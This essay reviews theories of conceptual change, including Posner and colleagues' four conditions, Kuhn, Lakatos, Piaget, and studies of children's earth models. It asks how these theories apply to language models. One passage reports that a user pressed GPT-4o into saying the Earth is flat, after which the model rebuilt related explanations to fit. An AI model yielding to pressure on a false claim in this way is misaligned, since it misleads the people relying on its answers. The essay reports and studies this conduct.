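# How people revise concepts that new information contradicts, and whether the same theories fit language models

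## What it means to revise a concept, for a person and for a language model

Conceptual change is the rebuilding of a concept on which much of a person's other knowledge depends. Researchers in psychology, education and the philosophy of science study how it happens, and why it so often fails, when people meet information that conflicts with their ideas. Much of the interest comes from the classroom, where students of every age struggle with some topics and ordinary teaching does little to help. *A History of Conceptual Change Research*, by the learning scientist diSessa, lists density, electricity, relativity, evolution and genetics among these topics. Since 2023, researchers have also used the field's ideas to design and interpret tests of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In these tests, a text or a user contradicts what the model would otherwise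 state.

### A changed fact and a changed concept

Someone who hears that a friend has moved away from Germany changes one belief. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) uses this example to illustrate the kind of belief that people update "without much fuss". The news has a few consequences, such as a new address and a different train to book, but the person doesn't have to rethink what a friend or a country is.

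A student learning Einstein's special theory of relativity has to revise several connected concepts, not just add a fact about clocks. According to the theory, two observers moving relative to each other can measure different amounts of time between the same two events, even if both their clocks work correctly. Whether two distant events happen at the same moment also depends on the observer, and so does the length of a moving rod. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian of science Kuhn (1962) wrote that the transition to Einstein's universe shifted "the whole conceptual web whose strands are space, time, matter, force".

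A person who visited the friend last week may be just as sure of the old address as of the steady flow of time, so confidence does not explain this difference. Sokol and her co-authors therefore separate certainty from what they call epistemic centrality, which is how many other beliefs, inferences and trusted sources a person would have to revise if a proposition turned out to be false. That Madrid is the capital of Spain is about as certain as a fact can be, but they rank it as the most peripheral of the five propositions they tested on models. They rank 2 + 2 = 4 as the most central, because counting and measurement presuppose it.

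Writers draw the boundary of conceptual change in different places. *Three Types of Conceptual Change*, by the psychologist Michelene Chi, distinguishes it from two easier kinds of learning: adding knowledge where a student has none, and filling gaps where the student's knowledge is correct but incomplete. In the harder case, according to Chi's *Two Kinds and Four Sub-Types of Misconceived Knowledge, Ways to Change It* (2013), the student already holds naive ideas that conflict with the concept to be learned. Conflict alone is too broad a test, because a friend's new address also contradicts the old one. In conceptual change in the strict sense, the contradicted idea must also be central. The philosopher Paul Thagard made a similar distinction in 1992. *Taking Up Thagard's Challenge* (Bozdag and De Benedetto, 2021) recounts how he challenged logicians who study belief revision, claiming that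 their traditional systems could model only the two most conservative types of change in his scheme.

### Assimilation and accommodation

The standard names for the two ways students handle new information in the classroom come from *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception* (Posner, Strike and colleagues, 1982). In assimilation, a student uses existing concepts to deal with something new. Accommodation is more radical, because the existing concepts are inadequate and the student has to replace or reorganise the central ones.

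Their interviews on special relativity show that a student can assimilate even a result that contradicts her concept of time. The students had finished a unit on the theory in an introductory physics course, and the interviewers asked them to solve problems aloud and did not correct them. One student, CP, responded to the prediction that two clocks would read differently by asking, "Time only goes at one rate, right?" She then read the derivation of the result and kept her view. She thought the strange readings did not "really mean all that much" because time was like potential energy, whose value depends on where one chooses to put the zero. This analogy let her accept the result and still believe that time is absolute.

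SL, a tutor on the same course, readily said that moving rods shorten and moving clocks run slow. But he thought the rod had a fixed length and only appeared shorter because of how he was looking at it. Anyone who marked only his answers could have concluded that he had revised his concept of length. Any test of a person or a program has the same problem if it records what the subject asserts but not what the subject does with it.

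The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had earlier applied the terms assimilation and accommodation to infants, whose first knowledge of the world consists of patterns of action such as sucking, looking and grasping. In *The Construction of Reality in the Child*, Piaget (1955) describes assimilation as conservative, because the child fits things into a pattern it already has. Accommodation is the source of change, because it alters the pattern to suit the things. Piaget held that neither occurs without the other. A baby who grasps an unfamiliar rattle treats it as one more thing to grasp and, at the same time, fits its fingers to the new shape. Posner and his co-authors instead treated the two as alternative outcomes, and added in a footnote that they were not committing themselves to Piaget's theories. Their version is more convenient for experiments, since a researcher can ask which of the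 two took place, but it also makes the distinction look sharper than Piaget thought it was.

The Cornell group drew their account of radical change from the philosophy of science, above all from Kuhn and Imre Lakatos. Kuhn described most research as work inside a paradigm, a body of recognised achievements that gives a scientific community model problems and solutions. Scientists try to fit each new finding into the paradigm. A finding that they try and fail to fit is an anomaly, and when anomalies persist, the community may lose faith in the paradigm and eventually replace it with an incompatible one. Kuhn called this replacement a scientific revolution. The meanings of words change along with the theory. Kuhn pointed out that people who called Copernicus mad for saying that the earth moved used "earth" to mean, in part, something that stays in place.

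Kuhn also saw that the same discovery can add to one group's knowledge but conflict with another's paradigm. Astronomers could simply add X-rays to what they knew, because nothing in their paradigm conflicted with the new radiation. But for physicists such as Kelvin and Röntgen, who worked on radiation or cathode-ray tubes, X-rays violated a paradigm. So whether information calls for accommodation depends on what the recipient already thinks. Kuhn got part of this outlook from Piaget, whose experiments with children he discovered through a footnote he came across by chance.

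The philosopher Lakatos gave a more detailed account of how scientists protect what is central. His radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos, 1973) describes Newton's three laws of mechanics and his law of gravitation as the "hard core" of a research programme, with a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses around it. If a planet strays from its predicted path, the Newtonian keeps the four laws and checks the assumptions about how the atmosphere bends light, or proposes an undiscovered planet whose pull would explain the motion. In Lakatos's view, scientists leave such a programme when a rival predicts surprising new facts while their own only explains away old ones.

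Lakatos presented this as a correction of Kuhn, whom he accused of making revolutions into "sudden, irrational changes in vision". That is not quite fair, because although Kuhn compared the change of allegiance to a conversion that proof cannot force, he also insisted that arguments persuade scientists, a few at a time. The Cornell group was closer to Lakatos on whether such change is rational. They held that "learning is a rational activity", in which students judge ideas on the evidence available to them, and they proposed four conditions that usually have to hold before a learner accommodates. They disagreed with Kuhn about the pace of change. Kuhn thought that a paradigm shift had to come all at once or not at all, though not necessarily in an instant, whereas they expected students to change piecemeal, with false starts and frequent reversals.

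### How a language model holds and receives information

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To write an answer, the program picks one of these words or fragments, adds it to the text and computes again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers. Many current models have billions of them. The weights start as random values, so the first predictions are useless. Training runs the model over an enormous amount of text, compares its prediction at each point with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable.

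A language model learns facts from the text it is trained on. After training on many sentences about Spain, it gives "Madrid" a high probability when the text so far reads "The capital of Spain is". That probability depends on a great many weights, most of which also affect other predictions, so an engineer can't look up and correct a single entry for Madrid as they could in a database. Parametric knowledge is the usual term for what a model can state from its trained weights without help from the prompt ("parameter" is another word for a weight).

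The context is the text that a model receives when it answers. It includes the developer's standing instructions, any documents or search results, and the conversation so far, including the model's own replies. The model computes p(x | c, θ), the probability of a next word x given the context c and the weights θ. New information can therefore reach the model through a change to either c or θ.

Suppose a user pastes in an article reporting that Spain has moved its capital to Barcelona and asks what the capital of Spain is. Researchers call this a context-memory conflict, because the context contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, which is stored in its weights. The model may answer "Barcelona", keep to "Madrid", or mention both. None of these answers changes the weights, so in a new conversation without the article, the model starts from "Madrid" again. Some chatbots seem to remember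 their users between conversations, but they commonly do this by saving notes and adding them to later contexts, which doesn't change the weights either.

The second way is fine-tuning, further training that changes the weights of an already trained model. Developers use it to turn a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions. Researchers can also use it to teach a model a claim they choose. If they fine-tune a model on many articles that treat Barcelona as the capital of Spain, its answer may change in every later conversation, even when the conversation includes none of those articles. Although the new weights replace the old ones, a differently worded question may still bring out the old answer.

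In people, reading and learning are not so cleanly divided, because someone who reads the article about Barcelona usually remembers some of it. A model can readily follow a text in its context but learns nothing lasting from doing so. An experimenter can therefore study reading and learning separately in a model, and a result about one need not hold for the other.

Whether new information reaches a model through its context or through training determines how long a change can last, but a researcher has to find out separately how much else changes with it. Context therefore can't be equated with assimilation, or training with accommodation. Fine-tuning might alter the answer to one question about Spain and leave every related answer as it was, which would hardly be the reorganisation that accommodation involves. A claim that exists only in the context can also change many related answers.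 In one of the conversations that Sokol and her co-authors published, a user pressed GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, into saying that the Earth is flat. The model then changed its accounts of the horizon, the disappearance of ships, and day and night to fit that claim, although its weights had not changed.

### What "belief" means here

Here, a model's belief is a claim that the model asserts and uses across tasks, with no implication that it has experiences or understanding. Researchers who use the word often add a similar disclaimer. Sokol and colleagues, for example, call their approach "functionalist, deflationary". They examine whether a model affirms a claim in its output, can give grounds for it, and reasons onward from it. By "endorsement", their word for affirming, they mean only that the output presents the claim as true.

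The phrase "across tasks" matters because a single assertion is weak evidence. A model may state a falsehood because the user told it to, because it is reasoning from a supposition, or because it has lost track of a long conversation. Sokol and her co-authors list such explanations for their own results. Their prompts discouraged hypothetical agreement and they excluded openly hypothetical replies, but they concede that the model could still have been pretending in some replies without saying so. They also looked for stable commitments only within single conversations. To show that GPT-4o believed in a flat Earth in the wider sense, someone would have to find the claim affecting its answers on other tasks, such as advising on a flight route or explaining time zones, preferably in a later conversation.

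### What models do and what they should do

Applying the human theories to language models raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The descriptive question is whether the theories describe how models behave when information contradicts them, and the normative question is whether the theories prescribe how models should behave.

Before anyone applied conceptual change research to language models, the psychologist Ohlsson (2013) criticized its starting point in *Beyond Evidence-Based Belief Formation*. He argues that researchers start from the norm that people ought to revise a belief when evidence contradicts it, observe that students don't, and then try to explain the deviation. He likens them to the ancient astronomers who decided that planets ought to move in circles because the circle was the perfect figure, and whose successors spent two thousand years explaining why the planets'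 observed movements differed. Ohlsson proposes that beliefs change mainly according to how useful they are for action, and less according to the strength of the evidence.

Ohlsson counts the Cornell group among his examples because they held that people must be dissatisfied with their present ideas before they change them, and that this dissatisfaction comes mainly from contrary evidence. His criticism applies to them in part. They did call learning rational, but they also described how students dismiss a finding that contradicts their ideas, for example by declaring it irrelevant or by deciding that science has nothing to do with the real world. They were not surprised that few students found their ideas weakened by such findings.

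Ohlsson argues that psychologists should set norms aside, because how people ought to think has no bearing on how they do think. Researchers who only want to describe a language model can do the same. A model's developers cannot, because they can train it to accept contradicting information more readily or to resist it, and must decide which they want. Suppose again that a user supplies the article about Barcelona. If the user asks for a summary, the model should presumably summarize the article as written. If the user asks for the capital of Spain, a good answer depends on whether the article is a hoax or a reliable report from after the model's training ended. Evidence about whether most people would believe the article does not settle how the model should answer, since a model could do better by differing from people here.

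The study by Sokol and colleagues shows how closely related the two questions can be. Drawing on research on people, they expect central commitments to be protected even against an argument that their holder cannot answer, and they then search for conversations in which models fail to protect them. This looks rather like the pattern that Ohlsson objects to, except that people now supply the ideal. That ideal is also partly conjecture because, as the researchers acknowledge, they did not test people in the same conversations, so nobody yet knows how many would keep their commitments.

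## The classic theory: four conditions for replacing a concept

Posner and colleagues asked when a person finds it reasonable to replace a central concept, and which of the person's other ideas influence the choice of a replacement. They proposed four conditions and described the learner's conceptual ecology, the existing concepts, commitments and standards a person uses to judge a new idea. diSessa describes their theory as the first and best-known rational model of conceptual change. A rational model holds that students, like scientists, keep their current ideas until they have good reasons to give them up.

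### The four conditions

The learner must be dissatisfied with the existing concept. Posner and his co-authors reasoned that scientists and students don't make major changes while they think smaller ones will work. So before accommodation, a person has probably collected unsolved puzzles and lost faith that the present concept can solve them.

The new concept must be intelligible, which means the learner has to form a coherent picture of what the theory as a whole claims. This takes more than knowing the words and symbols. Einstein built special relativity on two postulates: the laws of nature are the same for all observers who move uniformly relative to one another, and light in a vacuum has the same speed for all of them, however its source moves. A student can imagine a world in which either postulate is true, but will find it much harder to imagine one in which both are true, with everything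 they imply about space and time. If the student can apply the formulas, both he and his teacher may fail to notice that he hasn't formed this picture.

A person can understand an idea and still find it absurd, so the theory also requires initial plausibility. The new concept must at least seem able to solve the problems the old one left unsolved, and it should fit with the person's other knowledge. Before the twentieth century, physicists hesitated to accept geologists' claim that the earth was very old, because none of their theories could explain how the sun had supplied energy for so long.

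Finally, the new concept should be fruitful, meaning that it opens new areas of inquiry. Relativity did this for physicists, who used it to design particle accelerators and calculate the lifetimes of stars. The researchers were unsure how a teacher could demonstrate this in the limited time of an introductory course.

They presented these as conditions "common to most cases of accommodation", so one learner who changed a concept without being dissatisfied with it would not refute the claim. The conditions also depend on one another. Someone whose concept leaves many puzzles unsolved will probably still keep it if they have no intelligible and plausible alternative.

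### The conceptual ecology

The term "conceptual ecology" comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Posner and colleagues used it in opposition to the empiricist view that a mind starts blank and learns everything from the senses. They argued that a blank mind would stay blank, because it would have no means of investigating experience. Even in a major reorganisation a person keeps many existing concepts, and some of them guide the change. Five kinds seemed to them especially important:

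- Anomalies. The particular way in which the old idea fails affects which successor looks attractive.
- Analogies and metaphors, which can suggest a new idea and make it intelligible.
- Epistemological commitments. These are views about what counts as a successful explanation in a given field, together with general standards for knowledge, such as economy.
- Metaphysical beliefs about the ultimate nature of the universe, for example that it is orderly or that time is absolute. No observation refutes such a belief directly.
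- Other knowledge, which includes knowledge from other fields and any competing concepts.

The standards in this list explain why two people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Einstein believed a theory should agree with the facts and have naturally simple premises, and he held both principles so firmly that he gave up the common-sense notions of space and time. A student who does not care about simplicity lacks one of Einstein's reasons for accepting relativity. The student may still accept it, but only on what the group called non-rational grounds, such as because it is in the textbook.

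### Plausibility as anticipated fit

Initial plausibility, in this theory, is "the anticipated degree of fit of a new conception into an existing conceptual ecology". A new concept can seem plausible because it agrees with the learner's fundamental assumptions, other knowledge or past experience. It can also seem plausible because the learner can picture it in a way that matches their sense of what the world could be like, or because it seems able to solve a problem the learner knows about. Posner and colleagues thought that fundamental assumptions best explained why students found relativity so difficult. As long as a student is firmly committed to absolute space and time, relativity will seem wrong however clearly a teacher explains it.

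This definition puts radical ideas at a disadvantage, since most of these sources make a new concept more plausible the more it resembles what the learner already thinks. The exception is the ability to solve a known problem, which helps only if the learner knows of one. A student who sees nothing wrong with Newtonian time therefore has little reason to find relativity plausible. So a teacher who fails to make students dissatisfied with their current concept may well also fail to make the new one plausible.

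Later researchers tied plausibility less closely to how well an idea fits what a person already knows. In *Plausibility Judgments in Conceptual Change and Epistemic Cognition*, Lombardi, Nussbaum and Sinatra (2016) define plausibility as a judgment of potential truthfulness, and they doubt that a person always has to understand an idea before judging its plausibility.

### Why an anomaly rarely produces dissatisfaction

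Posner and colleagues considered accommodation the least likely response to an anomaly because it is the most difficult and people usually have easier alternatives. They can reject the theory behind the observation. For instance, astronomers who use the red shift of light to measure distance assume a wave theory of light, so anyone who rejects that theory can also reject the measurement. Students can also dismiss the finding as irrelevant or confine it to school science. Finally, they can reinterpret the finding to fit the old concept, which the group called "Newtonizing" when students did it to relativity. Later researchers distinguished seven responses to anomalous data.

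A learner has to accept four things before an anomaly causes dissatisfaction:

1. The learner understands why the finding is an anomaly.
2. The learner believes that it is necessary to reconcile the finding with existing concepts.
3. The learner wants to reduce inconsistencies among his or her beliefs.
4. The learner sees that attempts to assimilate the finding do not work.

As a made-up example, suppose each of the four conditions held for half the students in a class, independently of the others. Only one student in sixteen would meet all four, so a teacher could present a good anomaly and nearly everyone would still keep the old concept. In the relativity course, the study material included videotapes of two experiments, but the interviews gave little evidence that students were aware of any anomaly.

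Einstein fits the first condition awkwardly. The researchers acknowledged that his fundamental assumptions, rather than experimental failures, could be seen as driving his change of theory. By their account, the findings that contradicted Newton and agreed with Einstein came many years after he proposed his theory. Einstein's dislike of the old physics' lack of symmetry could count as dissatisfaction, but then dissatisfaction would not require an anomaly. They still advised teachers to rely on anomalies, because an introductory course is unlikely to teach students Einstein's standards of judgment. If the historical anomalies were too hard to follow or had played no part in the original change, teachers could use "retrospective anomalies", findings that expose a weakness in the old theory only in hindsight.

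### How students absorbed relativity into Newtonian ideas

Posner and colleagues interviewed students and several physics instructors in a self-paced college physics course that required no calculus. They gave the interviewees two problems and asked for reasons at each stage.

One problem concerned a light clock, an imaginary device in which a pulse of light bounces between two mirrors and each round trip counts as a tick. If the mirrors are a distance L apart and c is the speed of light, a tick lasts 2L/c for someone at rest beside the clock. An observer who sees the clock move sideways at speed v sees the light take a longer, slanting path. Since the light's speed is still c, the tick lasts (2L/c)/√(1 − v²/c²) for that observer. At 60% of the speed of light, each tick is 25% longer. A student working on the problem has to decide whether time itself can pass at different rates.

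The other problem concerned simultaneity and synchronising distant clocks. The interviewees read explanations from two points of view and then repeated them back. In one explanation, a traveller, E, passes A, and both set their clocks to zero. They send a signal to B, a distance d away. The signal takes d/c to arrive, so B sets his clock to d/c when he receives it. B concludes that his clock and E's agreed when E was at A. But moving clocks run slow, so E's clock is behind B's by the time E reaches B.

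Repeating an explanation was a poor sign of understanding it. ON, a student new to relativity, repeated the passage without hesitation but did not compare it with her own earlier attempt at the problem. ET, an instructor who had taught physics for years but never relativity, repeated it less neatly. He stopped partway to work out where the velocity came from, and later explained that he had read selectively, looking for whatever would clarify his own ideas. ON would probably have scored higher on a comprehension test, even though ET was the one using the theory to think.

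CP, who thought that time goes at only one rate, did not reject the derivation that contradicted her. But when the interviewer asked about absolute time after she had read it, she replied, "I can't say that's not true", and explained that a constant rate everywhere "just seems natural". She kept both the derivation and her belief by comparing time with potential energy, an analogy that, as the researchers observed, only had to satisfy her. The analogy fails because choosing a different zero for potential energy doesn't change the difference between any two points, whereas relativity changes the time between two events as well as the clock reading.

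SL, the tutor, had a more elaborate defence. He wanted objects to have fixed properties such as length and mass, and explanations to be in terms of objects and how they interact. So he gave the person travelling with the measuring rod "a little more right to say what is really happening" to it, which relativity does not do. He assumed that the shortening was a matter of perception and that someone could in principle explain slow clocks mechanically. He admitted that he did not see how to explain the clocks this way, "but I believe it can be done". Both assumptions worked much like the protective belt in Lakatos's account of science.

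HU came closest to meeting the conditions. He knew that particles called mesons last much longer in experiments than Newtonian mechanics predicts, and that relativity correctly predicts the longer lifetime. Because he believed that theories come from experimental evidence, this was enough to make relativity plausible to him: "once you see the facts, you can stretch your imagination". But he had also wrongly derived that two cameras passing each other would, at the same instant, take different pictures of the same two clocks. When the interviewer asked whether that bothered him, he said that it had at first, but that there was no reason to limit oneself to "one frame of mind". HU's tolerance for strange results made relativity acceptable to him, but it also kept him from noticing his mistake. Students who learn that physics may contradict common sense still need a way to tell which strange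 results are wrong.

### What the interviews can and cannot establish

Think-aloud interviews show how a particular person, such as CP or SL, reconciles a result with a belief, but five quoted people from one course are too few to show how many students do this. The interviews also did not test whether the four conditions bring about accommodation. Posner and colleagues took the conditions largely from the philosophy of science and used the interviews to illustrate them, and they did not follow anyone from the old concept to the new one. They also inferred CP's commitment to absolute time from her answers and then used that commitment to explain the same answers, which is reasonable as interpretation but gives no independent evidence that she held it.

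Rowlands, Graham and colleagues (2007), in *Conceptual Change Through the Lens of Newtonian Mechanics*, argue that an interviewer's question may evoke a misconception instead of revealing one the student already had. A student who has never wondered which forces act on a thrown ball may remember pushing a heavy box and answer that a force must be keeping the ball in motion. The interviewer would then record a theory of motion that the student had only just thought of. CP stated her belief in absolute time repeatedly, so she probably didn't invent it for a single question, but she may well have invented the comparison with potential energy on the spot.

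Posner and colleagues expected a novice to accept a few of a theory's claims and then adjust other ideas as the implications became clear. They warned against reading their conditions as a sequence in which a student becomes dissatisfied, understands relativity, finds it plausible and finally finds it fruitful. Students who had accepted Einstein's two postulates often became less committed to them once they realised how badly the postulates conflicted with Newtonian space and time. A learner may also have to try and fail to assimilate a new theory before accommodation can happen. CP and SL might therefore have been partway to accommodation, but a single interview could not distinguish that from a permanent compromise.

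### The revision of 1992

Ten years later, Strike and Posner gave up a good deal of this. They wrote, as quoted by Rowlands and colleagues, that misconceptions may be "weakly formed" and "may not even be formed prior to instruction". They now thought that a misconception might result from a misplaced metaphor. This changes the advice to teachers. If students arrive without a settled wrong theory, a teacher who presents them with many anomalies is trying to refute a theory they don't hold. Strike and Posner suggested making students aware that a scientific concept differs from its everyday counterpart.

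They also made the conceptual ecology less static. In their view, quoted in Özdemir and Clark's *An Overview of Conceptual Change Theories* (2007), the basic problem is to understand how the ecology's components interact and develop, and how the whole interacts with experience. Wittmann notes in *Using resource graphs to represent conceptual change* that the early assumption that people compare ideas rationally later gave way to the possibility that a concept changes without the thinker's awareness.

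The 1982 version of the theory remained more popular than the revision. Rowlands and colleagues report a count of 50 articles on conceptual change from four science education journals between 1980 and 2000, of which 72% cited the 1982 theory and 22% the revision. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because articles published before 1992 could not have cited the revision. Still, many educators evidently learned the theory in a form that two of its authors had abandoned. According to diSessa, many also organised their teaching around it, even though Posner and his colleagues maintained that their framework was epistemological and neither described psychological reality nor provided a model for instruction. Posner and his colleagues bear some responsibility for this, since their 1982 article ends with several pages of suggestions for teachers, including playing the adversary in the manner of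 Socrates. They did add that they had not yet examined whether any of the suggestions would work.

The revision did little about the lack of a definition of "concept". A footnote in the original article treats "commitments", "concepts" and "conceptions" as equivalent. In *Why "Conceptual Ecology" Is a Good Idea*, diSessa (2002) objects that "concept" covers things that people learn in quite different ways. An adult can learn "bluare", an artificial category for things that are both blue and square, in perhaps ten seconds. Children need time to learn "dog", but nearly all of them succeed without much explicit teaching. Many students fail to learn the physicist's concept of force even after long instruction. A theory that says only that one concept replaces another can't explain these differences. diSessa keeps the idea of an ecology but wants researchers to specify the many kinds of knowledge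 in it, in more detail than he thinks Strike and Posner intended. Özdemir and Clark find that many researchers who think of a student's knowledge as a collection of loosely connected pieces have also adopted the conceptual ecology while rejecting the 1982 mechanism.

### Motivation and the classroom

In *Beyond Cold Conceptual Change*, Pintrich, Marx and Boyle (1993) criticized the comparison between students and scientists. They called the classic theory "cold" because it explains learning by thought alone and leaves out what the learner wants. Scientists belong to a community that expects them to look for coherent explanations, and most come to want this themselves. A student may want to get a good grade or impress a classmate, and can do either without caring whether Newton's account of time agrees with Einstein's.

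This affects each of the four conditions. A student can't become dissatisfied with an idea without paying attention to the information that contradicts it, and making a new idea intelligible takes effort that an uninterested student may not put in. The classroom can discourage that effort. Drawing on the psychologist Arie Kruglanski's work, Pintrich and his co-authors suggested that time pressure and the demand for one correct answer lead students to seek "closure", an end to thinking about the question. In many school laboratories, students already know which result they are supposed to get, so they have little reason to be puzzled if they get another. Even an excellent anomaly may not change students' minds if the grading still rewards the quickest right answer.

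Posner and colleagues answered part of this in advance, writing in 1982 that motivation and emotion were not unimportant, but that their aim was to describe "what learning is, not what learning depends on". That defence works for a theory of when a change of mind is justified, but less well for one meant to predict when students will change their minds, because a prediction has to include whatever the change depends on. Strike and Posner more or less conceded the point in their revision, writing that an account of a learner's conceptual ecology needs to consider "motives and goals and the institutional and social sources of them".

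Pintrich and colleagues had much less evidence for their alternative than for the gap in the old theory, and they acknowledged that there was virtually no research on motivation and conceptual change. Most of the studies they relied on were correlational, and several measured how students said they studied. For example, students who wanted to understand the material more often reported relating it to what they already knew. An experiment by Graham and Golan came closer to showing a cause. They led some elementary school pupils to concentrate on a task and others on how well they were doing. The two groups remembered rhyming words equally well, but the pupils who concentrated on the task remembered more words when they had to process the meaning of sentences. This supports the idea that motivation affects how deeply pupils think, but it doesn't show that better motivated pupils are more likely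 to give up a mistaken concept, because remembering the words didn't require them to give one up.

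## What resists change: rival accounts from interviews with learners

Posner and colleagues described when a learner gives up a concept, but they left open what the old knowledge consists of, and therefore what has to change. Researchers who interviewed children and students about the earth, heat and force have proposed four main answers. Özdemir and Clark sort such answers into two camps. The first holds that a student's knowledge resembles a theory, whose parts support one another, while the second holds that it is a collection of elements that the student combines differently in different situations. Stella Vosniadou, Susan Carey and Michelene Chi belong broadly to the first camp, and Andrea diSessa is the leading member of the second.

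### Four accounts of a tossed ball

When someone throws a ball straight up, only gravity acts on it after it leaves the hand, if we ignore air resistance. Gravity slows the ball on the way up, stops it for an instant and speeds it up on the way down. Many students, including some who have taken physics courses, describe two forces instead. They think the hand gives the ball a force that rises with it and gradually runs out. They say this force balances gravity at the top, and the ball falls because gravity is then stronger. diSessa uses this example in his history of the field, and the four accounts each explain the students' answer differently.

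Vosniadou's explanation starts from a framework theory, a small set of assumptions about physical things that a child forms early and rarely notices. Vosniadou and Brewer (1994), in *Mental Models of the Day/Night Cycle*, call these assumptions presuppositions. One is that unsupported objects fall. Presuppositions limit how a child interprets both what she sees and what adults tell her. Within those limits she builds mental models, which she can run in her head to predict what will happen. With the ball, the relevant presuppositions would be that things stay at rest unless something moves them and that force is something an object has. A child who holds both would conclude that a rising ball contains a force. On this view, concepts change gradually as the learner suspends or revises one presupposition after another. This is hard because years of everyday experience support the presuppositions.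 The account would be weakened if a child's answers to many questions about the same thing fitted no single model.

Carey holds that the concepts themselves change. In *Science Education as Conceptual Change* (2000), she describes a concept as a unit of mental representation that corresponds roughly to a single word, such as "heat" or "weight". Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, distinguish several ways concepts change when a theory changes. One concept can split in two, as when the chemist Joseph Black separated heat from temperature. Two can merge, as when Galileo replaced Aristotle's natural and artificial motion with a single concept of motion. A concept can also change from a property to a relation, as weight did in Newton's physics.

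To understand the ball's motion, the student has to make two of these changes. They have to stop treating the throw and the fall as different kinds of motion, and start seeing force as a relation between the ball and something else, here the earth. Carey, following Kuhn, thinks the old and new concepts may not be translatable into each other. The student's "force" covers some of what a physicist would call momentum or energy. So when a teacher says that no force pushes the ball upward, the student may hear that nothing keeps it going, which seems plainly false. If someone could restate everything the student believes in the physicist's vocabulary, Carey's account would fail for that case, because the student would share the physicist's concepts and simply have false beliefs about them.

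Chi argues that a concept is hard to change when a student has put it in the wrong category. Chi (2003) names three basic categories: entities, processes and mental states. A student who thinks that a ball carries a force and uses it up is treating force as a substance, while a physicist treats it as an interaction. Moving force to another category is difficult because the category determines which properties seem sensible to the student, who therefore takes each new lesson to be about a substance. Chi considers other mistakes easier to fix. A teacher can refute a single false belief, and enough such corrections can fix a faulty picture of, for example, how blood circulates.

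Evidence that learners move freely between categories would count against Chi's account. The usual evidence for it is that students talk about heat or force as if they were substances. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because physicists also say that heat flows and that a rope transmits a force, and they still solve their problems correctly.

In diSessa's "knowledge in pieces" account, the student may have had no theory of the ball's motion before the interview. People hold many small, loosely organised impressions of how things work, which he calls phenomenological primitives, or p-prims. They include the ideas that more effort has more effect, that a stronger influence overcomes a weaker one and that effects die away. Each is useful in some situations. Asking what happens at the top of the toss may make the student think of balance, which requires a second force opposing gravity.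 Rowlands and colleagues raised a similar worry about questions that evoke misconceptions.

People, then, change which pieces they use in which situations. In *What changes in conceptual change?*, diSessa and Sherin (1998) describe some scientific concepts as "coordination classes", organised ways of reading the same kind of information from situations that look different. A student who has the physicist's concept of force can find the forces on a thrown ball, a book on a table and the moon. Learning to do this takes long practice, and a teacher has no single false belief to refute. diSessa's account would be less plausible if students gave consistent answers across situations that should bring different pieces to mind.

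In 2002 Ioannides and Vosniadou reported that most children gave stable answers about force, and that a few meanings of the word explained those answers. diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, closely replicated the study's method but could not confirm its result. When the researchers added new situations, students changed their answers in response to features that the proposed meanings left out. The students' ideas were not random, but no short list of meanings captured them.

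Later studies suggest that part of the disagreement comes from who was interviewed. Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring sources of variation in studies of knowledge structure coherence*, note that earlier studies in this series found differences between every city and country they compared. Their own study found none between two Turkish cities, but did find differences by grade level and academic major. If consistency varies this much with schooling, there may be no single answer to whether naive knowledge is coherent.

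### Children's models of the earth

The best-known evidence for coherent naive theories comes from astronomy. Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental models of the earth*, interviewed 60 children aged 6 to 11 and asked each child 48 questions. Most children began by representing the earth as a circle, but a child can answer "What shape is the earth?" by repeating what adults say. Other questions required them to use the idea that the earth is round. Many who had called the earth round said they would fall off if they walked on and on.

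The researchers then looked for a model that would account for all of a child's answers. According to PsyBlog's *How Children Learn the Earth Isn’t Flat*, 23 of the 60 children used the spherical earth of the textbooks. Twelve described a hollow sphere with people living on flat ground inside it. Eight described two earths, a flat one to stand on and a round one in the sky. Four described a sphere flattened at the top and bottom, where people live. One child described a flat rectangle and one a flat disc. The remaining 11 gave mixed answers that fitted no model.

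Vosniadou and Brewer call the hollow, dual and flattened earths synthetic models, because they combine what adults say with what the child already assumed. Two presuppositions, that the ground is flat and that unsupported things fall, explain most of them. A child who believes in two earths has kept both presuppositions and added a round earth in the sky. A child who believes in a hollow earth no longer thinks that the earth needs support, but still thinks that people would fall off its underside, and so puts them inside. The strongest point in favour of the account is that hardly any adult tells children that people live inside the earth, so a child who says so has presumably worked it out.

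The frequencies are less certain. In total, 24 children (40%) had synthetic models. Yet Vosniadou and Brewer wrote in a 1994 summary of the study that most first graders, about half of the third graders and somewhat less than half of the fifth graders had formed a synthetic model. These figures seem to agree only if the summary includes children who gave mixed answers, and those children are poor evidence for coherent models.

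Gavin Nobes, Georgia Panagiotaki and their colleagues suspected that the interview method had produced many of the children's strange models of the earth. In *Children's understanding of the earth in a multicultural community*, Nobes, Moore and colleagues (2003) questioned 167 Asian and white British classmates aged 4 to 8. The children chose among plastic models and fixed answers instead of drawing and explaining. Their combinations of choices were much as expected if they knew some facts and lacked others, and showed no sign of mental models. In *Children's representations of the earth*, Panagiotaki, Nobes and Banerjee then compared the methods directly with 59 six-year-olds. Naive models appeared more often when the children had to draw or answer open questions.

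A ranking task gave a similar result. In 2005, Nobes, Martin and Panagiotaki asked children to rank pictures of the earth by realism. The Psychologist reported that every child consistently ranked the spherical earth as most realistic, and none ranked the pictures as a believer in a flat earth would. Two thirds of the 7- to 10-year-olds also preferred pictures with people and sky all around the earth, while the 5- and 6-year-olds had no consistent preference about where people and sky belonged.

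The wording of the questions also made the answers hard to interpret. The anthropologist Ingold reread the interview with a girl called Darcy, whose answers fit the dual earth model. She called the earth round, then agreed that it was not round when the interviewer used "earth" to mean the ground. Ingold thinks she was consistent, because the word has two meanings. Nobes and Panagiotaki (2009), in *Mental models or methodological artefacts?*, gave the children's test to adults and also got "naive" answers, though very few of those adults can have believed that they lived inside a hollow ball.

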